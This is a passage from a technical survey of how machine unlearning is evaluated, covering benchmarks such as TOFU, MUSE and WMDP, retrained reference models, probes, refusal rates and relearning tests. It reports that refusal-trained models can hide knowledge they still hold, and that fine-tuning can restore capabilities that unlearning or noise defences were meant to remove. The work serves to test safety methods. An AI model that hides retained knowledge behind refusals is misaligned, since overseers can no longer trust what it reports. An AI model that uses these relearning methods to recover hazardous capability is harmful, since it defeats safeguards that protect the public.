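Free-response questions have no options to eliminate, and for most of them the chance of guessing correctly is close to zero. They work well for revealing knowledge that a model can still put into words. However, their floor is zero, and a model can reach it by refusing or writing nonsense. After gradient ascent, a TOFU model answered a question by repeating "always", which scored zero on every measure of remembering in the test.

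Scores also depend on how answers are graded. The correct answer about English got only 0.20 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* therefore uses another language model to judge whether an answer keeps the original meaning and reads naturally. This can recognize correct paraphrases and detect gibberish, but the results depend on the judge, which may score a fluent invention as remembered knowledge.

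Probes test for information inside the model, even when its answers reveal nothing. A probe can overstate what survived unlearning. For example, in an image network retrained without a class, a probe can still identify that class from general visual features. A probe can also miss information that has moved to another layer or that a simple classifier can't extract.

Easley and Farquhar found that hazardous and ordinary requests looked almost the same inside Gemma after LIRA, but were easier to tell apart after RMU. They compared the requests only along the direction that best separated the two groups before unlearning, so the distinguishing information could have moved elsewhere. LIRA's training had also directly rewarded making the groups hard to distinguish. The comparison concerns the topic of a request, not whether the model knows the answer. Easley and Farquhar warn that the knowledge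 may remain in a form the model can't express.

### Refusal and honesty

Gu and colleagues propose that an unlearned model should also indicate that it lacks the removed knowledge. They asked written questions based on WMDP's biology set and counted how often each model refused or expressed uncertainty. They then repeated the questions, because a refusal is an unreliable sign of missing knowledge if the model answers the second time.

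| Model | Refused at first | Refused both times | Chose "I don't know" in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| RMU, then trained to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 7.2% |

ReVa, Gu and colleagues' own method, records the model's internal state when it refuses a question, then trains the model to move towards that state on forget-set text. About three-quarters of the ReVa model's refusals survived the second question, compared with about 41% after ordinary training to say "I don't know". But the ReVa model chose "I don't know" on only 7.2% of the multiple-choice questions, so how often it gives this answer depends heavily on the format.

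When accuracy is at chance, refusals still distinguish a model that declines questions it can't answer from one that makes up answers. The RMU model almost never refused, and neither did the original model, although the original gets many of the biology questions wrong. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, the RMU model made up a description. That is worse for a user than a refusal, but it doesn't show that the model retains the facts.

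A high refusal rate does not prove that the knowledge was removed. When Gu and colleagues used a refusal-training method on a model that had not gone through RMU, the model learned to hide its knowledge, refusing many written questions but keeping a high score on the multiple-choice ones. A useful further check is to make a model choose an option on only the questions it refused, with the letters shuffled. If it gets 60% of them right, its refusals are hiding knowledge it still has.

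## Models that never saw the data as the reference

Easley and Farquhar, like Hu and colleagues, had to estimate how far unlearning should lower a WMDP score. Researchers can measure this directly if they retrain a model from scratch on the retain set alone. If the retrained model answers 37% of the questions correctly, a model that has forgotten the material should also score about 37%.

### Exact unlearning

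Retraining twice on the same data gives two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. The standard for exact unlearning therefore compares distributions of models. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set and $\text{Train}(D)$ the random model that comes out of training on $D$. In the definition that Yoon and colleagues use, unlearning is exact if

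$$\text{Unlearn}\big(\text{Train}(D), F\big) \overset{d}{=} \text{Train}(D \setminus F)$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Someone who received a model from one of the two sides could only guess which side it came from.

Large models rarely meet this standard, so most work only requires the two distributions to be close. One version, borrowed from differential privacy, requires for every set of outcomes $S$ that

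$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta$$

and the same with the two models swapped. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier for one kind of model than for the other. Yoon and colleagues leave the choice of distance open, and researchers may compare weights, internal states or outputs. An unlearned model can be close to a retrained one on one of these and far from it on another.

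### TOFU's forget quality

TOFU makes retraining affordable by using facts that no model has seen before. Its makers fine-tune one model on 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, and a second one, from the same starting point, without the authors to be forgotten. For each forget-set question $q$, they compute a truth ratio:

$$R(q) = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(w_i \mid q)^{1/|w_i|}}{P(c \mid q)^{1/|c|}}$$

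Here $c$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, the $w_i$ are five wrong answers, and $|\cdot|$ is an answer's length in tokens. The exponents keep longer answers from scoring lower just because of their length. Suppose the original model gives 0.8 per token to the correct answer and 0.2 on average to the wrong ones, a ratio of 0.25. The retain-only model might give 0.40 and 0.36, a ratio of 0.9. An unlearned model that gives 0.05 and 0.30 has a ratio of 6, well past the retain-only reference of 0.9.

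Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between the two models' collections of ratios:

$$\text{gap} = \max_t \big| F_u(t) - F_r(t) \big|$$

$F_u(t)$ and $F_r(t)$ are the shares of questions on which the unlearned and the retain-only model have a ratio of at most $t$. A high p-value means the test detected no clear difference between the two distributions, so a method can fail by removing too much as well as too little.

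A high p-value can also mean that there were too few questions. With 40 questions (two authors), the gap has to reach about 30 percentage points before the test rejects at the usual 5% level. With 400 questions, it has to reach only about 10. The same imperfect method may therefore pass on a small forget set and fail on a large one. The test also doesn't account for which question each ratio belongs to. A model that retains knowledge of half the authors and overshoots on the rest could, in principle, produce a collection of ratios that matches the reference.

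Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers use TOFU without the retain-only model and count a method as successful if the unlearned model no longer reproduces the answers. These papers leave out the part of the benchmark that could detect overshooting.

### MUSE's privacy leakage

MUSE, another benchmark for language models, has six criteria. One of them measures privacy leakage with a membership-inference attack:

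$$\text{privacy leakage} = \frac{\text{AUC}_u - \text{AUC}_r}{\text{AUC}_r} \times 100\%$$

AUC is the chance that the attack rates a random forget-set text as less familiar to the model than a random text from outside the training data. The subscripts again stand for the unlearned and the retrained model. A score of zero means the two models have the same AUC. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.25 scores −50%, because the forget set is still more familiar to it than new text, and one with an AUC of 0.75 scores +50%, because unlearning has made the forget set less familiar than new text. GUARD-IT's attack scores of about 0.25 used the opposite scale, so they correspond to about +50% here.

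The retrained model's AUC need not be 0.5. If the forget texts are unusual in style, it might be 0.6, and then an unlearned model at 0.5 scores −17%, even though 0.5 would look perfect without the reference. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) reports a real case in a model that answers questions about images. The attack separated forget questions from new ones better in the retrained model than in the original (0.19 against 0.01, where 0 is chance). With only 100 forget questions, some of that difference may be noise.

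MUSE compares against a retrained model on only some of its criteria. It measures verbatim and factual memorisation with ROUGE-L and counts a lower score as better, regardless of how a retrained model would score. A method that removes too much can therefore score better on those two criteria and worse on privacy leakage.

### Why a low score needs a reference

Yoon and colleagues argue that a low forget score without a stated reference model shows only that the model failed to produce certain answers, which can also happen when the knowledge is suppressed but still present. The score may also be too low, since a model retrained without the forget data can still give partly correct answers, or fully correct ones when the same facts appear elsewhere in its training data.

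The main example is a company that trained a model on another developer's mathematical solutions without permission and now has to unlearn them. If the model refuses those problems but keeps the skill it gained from them, it will still pass an unlearning test on the same problems. Exact unlearning should reduce the model's general mathematical ability to that of a reference model that never saw the solutions, even if the company would rather keep the extra ability. It should not reduce the ability further, because unlearning should not suppress a capability that the reference model has.

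Khan and colleagues' results show that lower accuracy on the forget questions doesn't always mean better unlearning. Their original models answered 95–100% of these questions correctly, and models trained without them still answered 77–85% correctly. They ran six unlearning methods at three learning rates and measured how far each result was from the retrained model's accuracy on forgotten and retained questions together. For the model LLaVA on one benchmark, the methods with the lowest forget accuracy were mostly the closest to the retrained model at the lowest learning rate. At the highest rate, methods with lower forget accuracy were always farther from it. The strongest updates had pushed forget accuracy far below the retrained model's and ruined accuracy on the retained questions too.

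Developers who unlearn for safety can object that they have no reason to stop at the score of a model retrained without the data. If that model can work out a dangerous procedure from ordinary textbooks, matching its score protects nobody. Yoon and colleagues accept this aim and agree that withholding answers is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs. They want researchers to give this goal a separate name and evaluate it on its own terms, since what the model may say is decided by a policy rather than a list of training documents.

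For someone following Yoon and colleagues, unlearning succeeds when the forget set no longer makes a difference to the model, though the model may still be unsafe. A safety developer instead needs to prevent users from getting the capability out of the model, even when they try hard, and a model can meet that standard while the documents still influence it.

A reference model is also useful for the safety aim. Suppose the original model scores 65%, the model retrained without the documents scores 40%, and the safety target is 25%. Removing the documents' influence can account for at most 25 of the 40 points by which the score must fall. The other 15 have to come from removing more data or from suppression, which may not last. A filtered model, pretrained without any data on the subject, would be a better reference for that target.

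### Equal outputs and different internal states

A network can give exactly the same outputs as a retrained one and still hold the forgotten information. For example, it could store the class of each image in entries of its internal state that the output layer multiplies by zero. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove that matching outputs don't guarantee matching internal states, and measure how large the mismatch is in practice.

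They made image classifiers forget one class of CIFAR-10 and compared the results with ten networks retrained without it. Separately trained networks arrange their features differently, so the comparison can't go entry by entry. Yong and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top \rangle}{\lVert XX^\top \rVert \, \lVert YY^\top \rVert}$$

$X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' activations on the same images, one row per image. $XX^\top$ lists how similar each pair of images is inside the first network, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second. CKA is 1 if the two patterns of similarity are the same. The table shows averages over the ten retrained networks.

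| Network | Accuracy, forgotten class | Accuracy, other classes | CKA with retrained, forgotten class | CKA with retrained, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.35% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| An eleventh retrained network | 0.00% | 98.74% | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 98.98% | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 97.87% | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| SSD | 0.00% | 97.39% | 0.603 | 0.897 |
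| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.90% | 0.630 | 0.891 |

All four methods look like retraining when judged by accuracy. But on images of the forgotten class, SCRUB and Amnesiac produced networks that were less similar to the retrained networks than the original was. SSD closed about a tenth of the gap between the original's similarity of 0.580 and 0.800, and POUR-D, which works directly on internal states, closed less than a quarter.

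A low CKA shows that two networks' representations differ, not that the old information survived. The Amnesiac model, with a CKA of 0.087, is so different from both the original and the retrained networks that scrambled representations are a more natural explanation than retained information.

Yong and colleagues also checked the direction in which each network's average activation had moved from the original's. On the forgotten class, SCRUB's shift was in almost the same direction as retraining's, with a cosine of 0.925. On other images the cosine was −0.280, compared with 0.543 for the eleventh retrained network. The 0.543 probably overstates how similar the retrained networks' shifts are, because both shifts are measured from the same original average, and three unrelated averages of equal length would already give a cosine of 0.5. This effect does not raise the cosine for an unlearned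 network that has barely moved.

The linear probes in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* test more directly what information is left. When Gao and colleagues had networks forget several classes at once, the gap to the retrained network in probe accuracy on the forgotten classes was much clearer than with the single CIFAR-100 class described earlier.

| Classes forgotten | Original | Retrained | Unlearned with random labels |
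|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of CIFAR-10's 10 | 94.0% | 67.3% | 90.3% |
| 10 of CIFAR-100's 100 | 75.9% | 60.9% | 72.1% |
| 20 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 | 66.1% | 30.4% | 57.8% |

The unlearned networks' output accuracy on these classes was between 0% and 1%, almost the same as the retrained networks'. But the probe found 11 to 27 points more information in the unlearned networks than in the retrained ones.

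In another test, Gao and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network with random labels. Accuracy fell to 0% on the forgotten class and stayed at 93.4% on the others. The earlier layers were unchanged, so the features had lost nothing, yet an output test can't distinguish this network from one retrained without the forgotten class.

The size of the gap also depends on the kind of probe. A linear probe produced the 15-point gap described earlier between the random-label and retrained networks for one CIFAR-10 class. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest average activation gave 80.3% and 47.1%, a gap of 33 points.

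Gao and colleagues propose a method that ties each output weight to the average features of its class. Combined with an earlier method, UNSIR, it lowered linear probe accuracy to 31.2%, against 77.4% for the retrained network. They present results below the retrained level as a strength. Exact unlearning aims to match the retrained network, so by that standard 31.2% is 46 points too low. The lower accuracy is an improvement only if the goal is to remove the information regardless of what retraining would have left.

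Khan and colleagues found a similar split in three vision-language models that were larger, with about 7 billion parameters each. Of their 234 unlearned models, 170 kept at least 70% accuracy on the retained questions. Compared with the original model, 132 of these were closer to the retrained model in their accuracies, but 159 were farther from it in their activations, typically by 13–31%.

The second number shows only that the methods didn't move the model towards the retrained model, not that the knowledge remained. An edit at right angles to the direction of the retrained model, and half as long as the starting distance between the two, would by itself leave the edited model 12% farther away. Each setting also had only one retrained model, so the distance between two such models is unknown.

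Their evidence that knowledge survived comes from a smaller test. They trained LLaVA on each question with its options in several orders, so that it learned the content and not just a letter. After unlearning, they took the forget questions that a model got wrong in the original order and retested them with the options reordered. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, unlearned models answered 25% of these correctly in all the other orders, compared with 6% for the retrained model. The effect depends on the data, since the figures on the other benchmark were 9% and 7%.

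### Variation between retrained models

A single retrained model is one draw from a distribution. In Yong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the interval for the CKA between two retrained networks on the forgotten class ran from 0.777 to 0.836. An unlearned network with a CKA of 0.79 would fall within that range, but compared with a single reference value of 0.83, it would look like a partial failure.

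A method therefore counted as different from retraining only if it fell outside the interval in at least 95% of resamplings of the ten networks. Six of the seven methods did so on all six measures. The seventh, POUR-P, was inconclusive on two. The procedure isn't perfect, since the eleventh retrained network should have passed on every measure but was inconclusive on one. Ten networks are also few for estimating an interval. But the gap between 0.63 and 0.777 is too large for these limitations to matter much.

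Image researchers had adopted repeated retraining earlier. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 unlearning methods on five datasets and two architectures, with the original and retrained models trained from the same ten starting points. Including the search for good settings, the study ran unlearning on more than 100,000 models. The best method from a 2023 unlearning competition was less reliable on other datasets and architectures. Repeating a large language model's pretraining ten times is impractical, so the natural variation between retrained language models is usually unknown.

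### When the comparison is invalid

A retrained model is informative only if the original had learned something that the retrained one lacks. Khan and colleagues turn this into conditions that researchers should check before unlearning. The original must score at least 15 points higher than the retrained model on the forget questions, the two must score within 3 points of each other on the retained questions, and no forget question may have a copy in the retain set. The scoring rule must also separate right answers from wrong ones, and the training code must work as intended.

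These conditions are easy to violate. The image benchmark MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats each one with the options reordered. A random split of 1,000 rows leaves copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set, so the "retain-only" model has seen those questions. When prompts didn't list the options, a lenient scoring rule counted an untrained model as giving the right letter 87% of the time and a deliberately wrong letter 84% of the time. The same kind of rule shrank the gap between the original and the retrained model from 18 points to 4. When Khan and colleagues trained for one epoch instead of the intended number, the run finished without an error but the model had memorised almost nothing.

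The 15-point threshold is a judgement. MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of invented people, would have passed a threshold of 12, since the original model led by 12.7 points on it. The better reason to exclude it is that sampling error on 100 questions is about 4 or 5 points, which is large relative to its whole range of 12.7.

### Exact deletions that a test can't see

Even a valid reference doesn't help if the test can't detect the deletion. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* by retraining without one chosen example at a time. The deletion is then exact, so any failure to detect it is due to the test. In an experiment with 502 retrained models, a membership-inference attack missed many deletions. For 7.8% of the targets, it succeeded only with access to activations outside the 36 dimensions that the output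 layer uses.

A simpler experiment shows why this happens. Luo and colleagues trained a model to produce colour-shape pairs from 256 examples, one for each combination of 16 colours and 16 shapes. They then retrained it without one pair, such as the red circle, and drew 1,020 samples. One kind of evaluator counted colours and shapes separately, and another counted pairs. An evaluator had to detect that deletion at least 90% of the time and raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time after any other deletion.

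The pair counts met this standard for all 256 pairs, while the separate counts met it for none. Deleting the red circle lowers the expected number of red samples from 64 to 60, a drop of about half the normal random variation, and deleting a red square lowers it just as much. The expected number of red circles falls from 4 to 0. An intact pair fails to appear in only about 1.8% of trials, so its absence is a reliable sign of deletion.

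More samples didn't always help. With 8,192 samples, one of the two pair-counting rules still worked for every target, but the other raised too many false alarms to work for any of them.

If a test finds no difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one, researchers need to know whether the test could have detected one, which they can check by running it on deletions known to be exact. Tests are most likely to miss a difference when only a single record is deleted. Removing a whole subject from the training data changes a model far more, so the separate-counts result is weak evidence about whether WMDP could detect the loss of most biology knowledge.

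### Substitutes for retraining

When retraining is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues ask researchers to use the best available substitute and state what it does and doesn't approximate. They suggest repeating only the fine-tuning stage, studying smaller models, or using a checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training. They don't measure how much each substitute differs from true retraining, so most of the likely biases below are inferred.

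Fine-tuning on fictitious facts, as in TOFU, gives the cleanest reference, because the original and reference models can start from the same pretrained model and the facts appear nowhere else. However, the original model learns the facts late and in a short burst of training. Khan and colleagues warn that such knowledge may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, which would make unlearning methods look better than they are. The knowledge can also be shallow. When they rearranged the answer options, the original model's lead on the forget questions fell in most settings from about 20 points to between 5 and 11, because much of what the models had to forget was the exact form of the questions.

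A smaller model can be retrained in full, but it probably infers less from the retained data than a large one does. If a small retrained model scores 30% and a large retrained model would have scored 40%, a large unlearned model at 40% will wrongly seem to have 10 points left to remove. Smaller models also tend to memorise less, so an unlearning method may seem to work fully on a small model only because there was little to remove. Comparing several sizes would show whether the gap between the original and retrained models grows with size, but extrapolating to a much larger model would be a guess.

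A checkpoint saved before the model saw the forget set is the right size and needs no new training, but it also lacks everything else the model learned later. Suppose it scores 38% on the forget questions, and later training on unrelated text would have raised that to 45%. A perfectly unlearned model would then score 7 points above the checkpoint and appear to have kept some of the capability. The checkpoint is most useful when the forget set came in one block near the end of training. Hazardous biology is scattered through web text from the start, so there may be no useful checkpoint that predates it.

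Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, test unlearning without a retrained model. They split a set of forget examples into two random halves and measure the statistical dependence between the model's activations on them. They reason that examples trained on together leave a shared trace in the weights, so the dependence should be higher for training data than for new data. They also measure this dependence for examples known to be in the training data and for others known to be outside it. Unlearning passes if the result for the forget examples is closer to that of the second group.

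This test replaces the reference model with two reference datasets, and it has its own error rate. On CIFAR-10 with a random 10% of the images removed, a network retrained without those images passed on only 87% of forget subsets using its outputs, and 94% using the layer before. Unlearning methods should be compared with those scores rather than with 100%. On the outputs, the random-labels method reached 84%, which is indistinguishable from retraining given the variation between runs, while the Unroll method reached 3%.

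Accuracy on the forgotten images leads to a different conclusion about the random-label network than the dependence test does. The retrained network classified 93.3% of these images correctly and the random-label network 98.6%, close to Unroll's 99.2%. Either the dependence test misses something that survives in the random-label network, or that network's high accuracy comes from what it learned from other images. Only further comparisons with retrained networks could show which explanation is right. The dependence test also can't distinguish deliberate unlearning from general damage, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It is better suited to removing randomly chosen records than a whole subject, because for a whole subject it is harder to find new examples that resemble the forget set in everything except membership in the training data.

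## Relearning tests and the control they need

The comparisons so far measure an unlearned model without training it further. A relearning test trains the model a little more and measures how fast, or how far, the capability returns. If the model still has the knowledge, a little training should restore the capability, whereas a model without the knowledge has to learn the material from scratch. A quick return therefore looks like evidence that unlearning hid the knowledge instead of removing it.

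Relearning tests are hard to interpret because fine-tuning can also teach a model new information. If the training data contain the answers, almost any model will score higher afterwards, whether or not it knew them before. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object to relearning time for this reason. The measure lacks "a reliable baseline for comparison", so nobody can say how many fine-tuning steps would indicate removal.

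Suppose an unlearned model scores 26% on a four-option test and 50% after fine-tuning. A control model that never had the capability also starts at 26% and gets identical fine-tuning. If the control reaches 30%, the training accounts for about 4 points of the unlearned model's gain, and the other 20 probably come from knowledge that was already in its weights. If the control reaches 49%, the training alone can explain nearly the whole gain, so the result is little evidence of hidden knowledge. It doesn't show that unlearning worked either, since enough training would bring both models to the same score. Scores from earlier in the training may still separate them. If the unlearned model had reached 45% when the control was at 28%, it had a head start that the final scores don't show.

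The original model can supply the top of the scale if it gets the same fine-tuning. With $U$, $C$ and $O$ for the scores of the unlearned, control and original models after training,

$$\text{share surviving} = \frac{U - C}{O - C}$$

If the original reaches 66%, the share is 20/36, or 56%, with the first control and 1/17, or 6%, with the second. The 6% is very uncertain, because an error of two points in $U$ would change it by about 12 percentage points. The formula assumes that the unlearned model and the control learn equally well from new data, which may be false if unlearning damaged the model.

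### Training on facts that don't give away the answers

Deeb and Roger choose training data that can't reveal the test answers. They unlearn a set of independent facts, fine-tune the model on some of them, and test it on the rest. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man was released. If training on the first fact restores the model's recall of the second, that second fact must still have been stored in the model after unlearning.

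They define removal in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, removal requires

$$I\big(U(\theta),\, Y\big) = 0$$

The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning removed this fact, the model's weights should not differ in any predictable way from what they would be if the founding year were 1949. High accuracy on the test facts shows that the information is still in the weights, but low accuracy doesn't show that it is gone, because another way of recovering it might work.

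In 2024, Deeb and Roger applied this test to Llama 3 8B after unlearning with RMU, gradient difference or training on wrong answers. The facts came from historical dates, MMLU and WMDP. WMDP needed heavy pruning because many of its questions overlap, and an aggressive filter left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. Each run used 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. They reported

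$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after fine-tuning}}$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%.

The recovery rate is not corrected for guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a model that only guessed would still have a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, or 79% of the original's accuracy above chance. Most of the knowledge would have survived, but less than 88% of it.

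The results were different for birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had to teach the model before unlearning them. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for gradient difference and the wrong-answer method were below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing would give a rate of about 25%, so those two rates show little sign of hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts only superficially, which would explain why they are easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, as Khan and colleagues warned.

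To check that the birthdays were independent, Deeb and Roger gave the same kind of fine-tuning to a model that had never seen any of them. Its highest accuracy was 31.2%. On 157 questions, the best score from ten independent rounds of guessing would average about 30%, so the training facts apparently taught the model little or nothing about the test facts.

An earlier version of the experiment failed on this point because a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and fine-tuning brought back the unlearned information. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers replaced them and the finding reversed. Most of the information no longer came back after unlearning with gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

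Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could detect knowledge known to be present. They taught the birthdays to a model by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of these raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. They still expect the test to miss knowledge if an unlearning method hides each fact in a different part of the network.

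Skills can't be divided into independent parts for training and testing, as some facts can. Training a model on some programming problems makes it better at others, so however the problems are split, the training would teach what the test measures. Relearning tests of skills therefore need a control model for comparison.

### The same training for a model that never had the capability

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, ran this comparison on models that generate images. They made one model forget the digit 1 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and another forget male faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They then trained each unlearned model for 50 steps on 20 forgotten images and did the same with a model retrained without the forgotten class. If $p$ is the share of generated images that show the forgotten class, their measure is

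$$\frac{\text{change in } p \text{ for the unlearned model}}{\text{change in } p \text{ for the retrained model}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the unlearned model relearns as much as one that never saw the class. On CelebA, the four unlearned models had ratios between 1.33 and 1.53, and Mandal and Gottwald conclude that those models still encoded the forgotten faces. The published ratios are consistent with a rise of 70 images out of 128 for the retrained model and 93 to 107 for the unlearned models. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in which images the models generated. However, each figure comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

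Membership inference could not have revealed the difference, because even against the original model the attack scored about 0.5 on the male faces, the same as guessing.

On MNIST, the ratios were between 0.26 and 0.32 for five methods and 0 for gradient ascent. Mandal and Gottwald take the slow relearning as a sign of successful unlearning, but a model that simply lacked the digit would have a ratio near 1. The unlearned models learned it more slowly than that, which could be a side effect of how the methods changed the weights. Gradient ascent also left its model unable to draw digits, so the model could not relearn the digit 1 from a few examples. Its image-quality score was 612, compared with 21 for the original model (lower is better).

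The best available controls for hazardous knowledge in language models come from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about biological threats. All the models had the same architecture and were trained on the same number of tokens. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before any fine-tuning. The "guessable" questions are those that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone.

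| Training data | All questions | Guessable questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

A model that never saw most of this material therefore still answered about 40% of the questions correctly. If an unlearning method lowered the unfiltered model's accuracy to 27%, it would have removed 93% of the capability with chance as the baseline, or 200% with the strongly filtered model as the baseline.

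Filtered models could also score lower because their training data contained fewer multiple-choice questions. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, with biological research removed. Both gained about 2 points on the harder questions, so less exposure to the format doesn't explain the gap.

They then gave the same further training to the filtered models and to models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal states on hazardous text. After training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles evidently taught the filtered models nothing relevant, so the knowledge that the circuit-broken models regained must have been there already.

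When the training data were about the filtered subject, a rise in score could come from learning that subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards applied after pretraining.

A filtered model is an imperfect control because no filter matches the hazardous material exactly. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the keyword list caught about 98% of the target documents, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were not targets. The strongly filtered model therefore also lost much harmless biology from its training data, which may make it slower to learn the subject. Comparing an unlearned model with it could then overstate how much the unlearned model had kept.

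### How long filtering lasts

A filtered model can also learn what its developers withheld. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues measured how long the effects of filtering last in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, and compared models of the same size.

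One test measures how well a model's ranking of mutation effects correlates with laboratory results. On viral proteins, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, and had no significant effect in smaller models. The gap grew because the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest model without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. Filtering barely changed performance on other proteins.

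Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size. Larger models required more resources to recover, but the amount was still modest for the largest one. Each combination of model size and filter was trained only once, so the trend with size is less certain than the recovery. The models had not been trained on viral data, apart from anything the filter missed, so the recovery was mostly new learning. Without a control, someone could easily have mistaken it for the return of hidden knowledge.

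Maiwald and colleagues counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model's performance before fine-tuning. Another of their experiments shows why the unfiltered model should get the same extra training. They fine-tuned a filtered model on mutation data from non-viral proteins only, and its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model, which implies an initial gap of about 0.116. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two fine-tuned models was 0.091, only about 22% smaller than the initial gap. Most of the filtered model's gain came from getting better at the task in general, as the unfiltered model also did.

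### Form, step budget and learning rate

Deeb and Roger's test works only if training on some facts makes the model more likely to use others. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026) that this effect depends more on the form of the training sentences than on their topic.

They unlearned ten of TOFU's invented authors and tested whether the model could still give the authors' full names. One set of training questions was about the same authors but asked for other details, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, but of different authors. To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one string into another:

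$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

"Cat" becomes "cart" with one edit, and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is 0.75. The name questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about other details.

After all three unlearning methods, the name questions about other authors restored more of the forgotten names than the questions about the same authors did. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the name questions brought names back with only a few updates, while the same-author questions brought back none, even though they contain the missing names. The model can't have learned the answers from the name questions, because the missing names don't appear in them. A researcher who had used only the same-author questions would have found no recovery and might have concluded that the names were gone.

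*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also explains why an earlier benchmark, BLUR, found that the topic of the training data was decisive. BLUR measured recovery after one pass through each training set, but the sets had different sizes, so some models got more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak. When each run had the same number of steps and was judged by its highest score, the advantage of on-topic data largely disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text produced about as much recovery as text about the characters.

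The filler can't have taught the model anything about Harry Potter, but the rise in score may not come entirely from recovered knowledge. The score measured how closely the answers' wording matched the original model's. If unlearning had left the model writing gibberish, any training that restored normal sentences could raise this score a little. Giving a retrained model the same filler would show how much of the rise to discount. The retrained model's score should also be the highest from its run, because taking the best of several noisy measurements raises any model's result.

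The learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights, can matter as much as the data. Deeb and Roger tested a model whose developers had added noise to its internal states to make harmful fine-tuning harder. They fine-tuned it with a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, and their best result matched what they got by fine-tuning the original model. A researcher who tried only one unsuitable setting could have reported that the defence worked.

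Fine-tuning both models identically is not always a fair comparison, because an obstructed model may need different settings from the control before it learns anything. Researchers can try the same list of settings on both models and compare the results at each setting as well as each model's best result. If the unlearned model lags at some settings but its best result beats the control's, the lag came from the settings and not from missing knowledge.

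### Training a model to relearn slowly

Some developers now treat slow relearning as the aim of unlearning. In April 2026, Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, proposed a measure that adds up a model's remaining error over $K$ steps of relearning:

$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \big( E_t - E^* \big)$$

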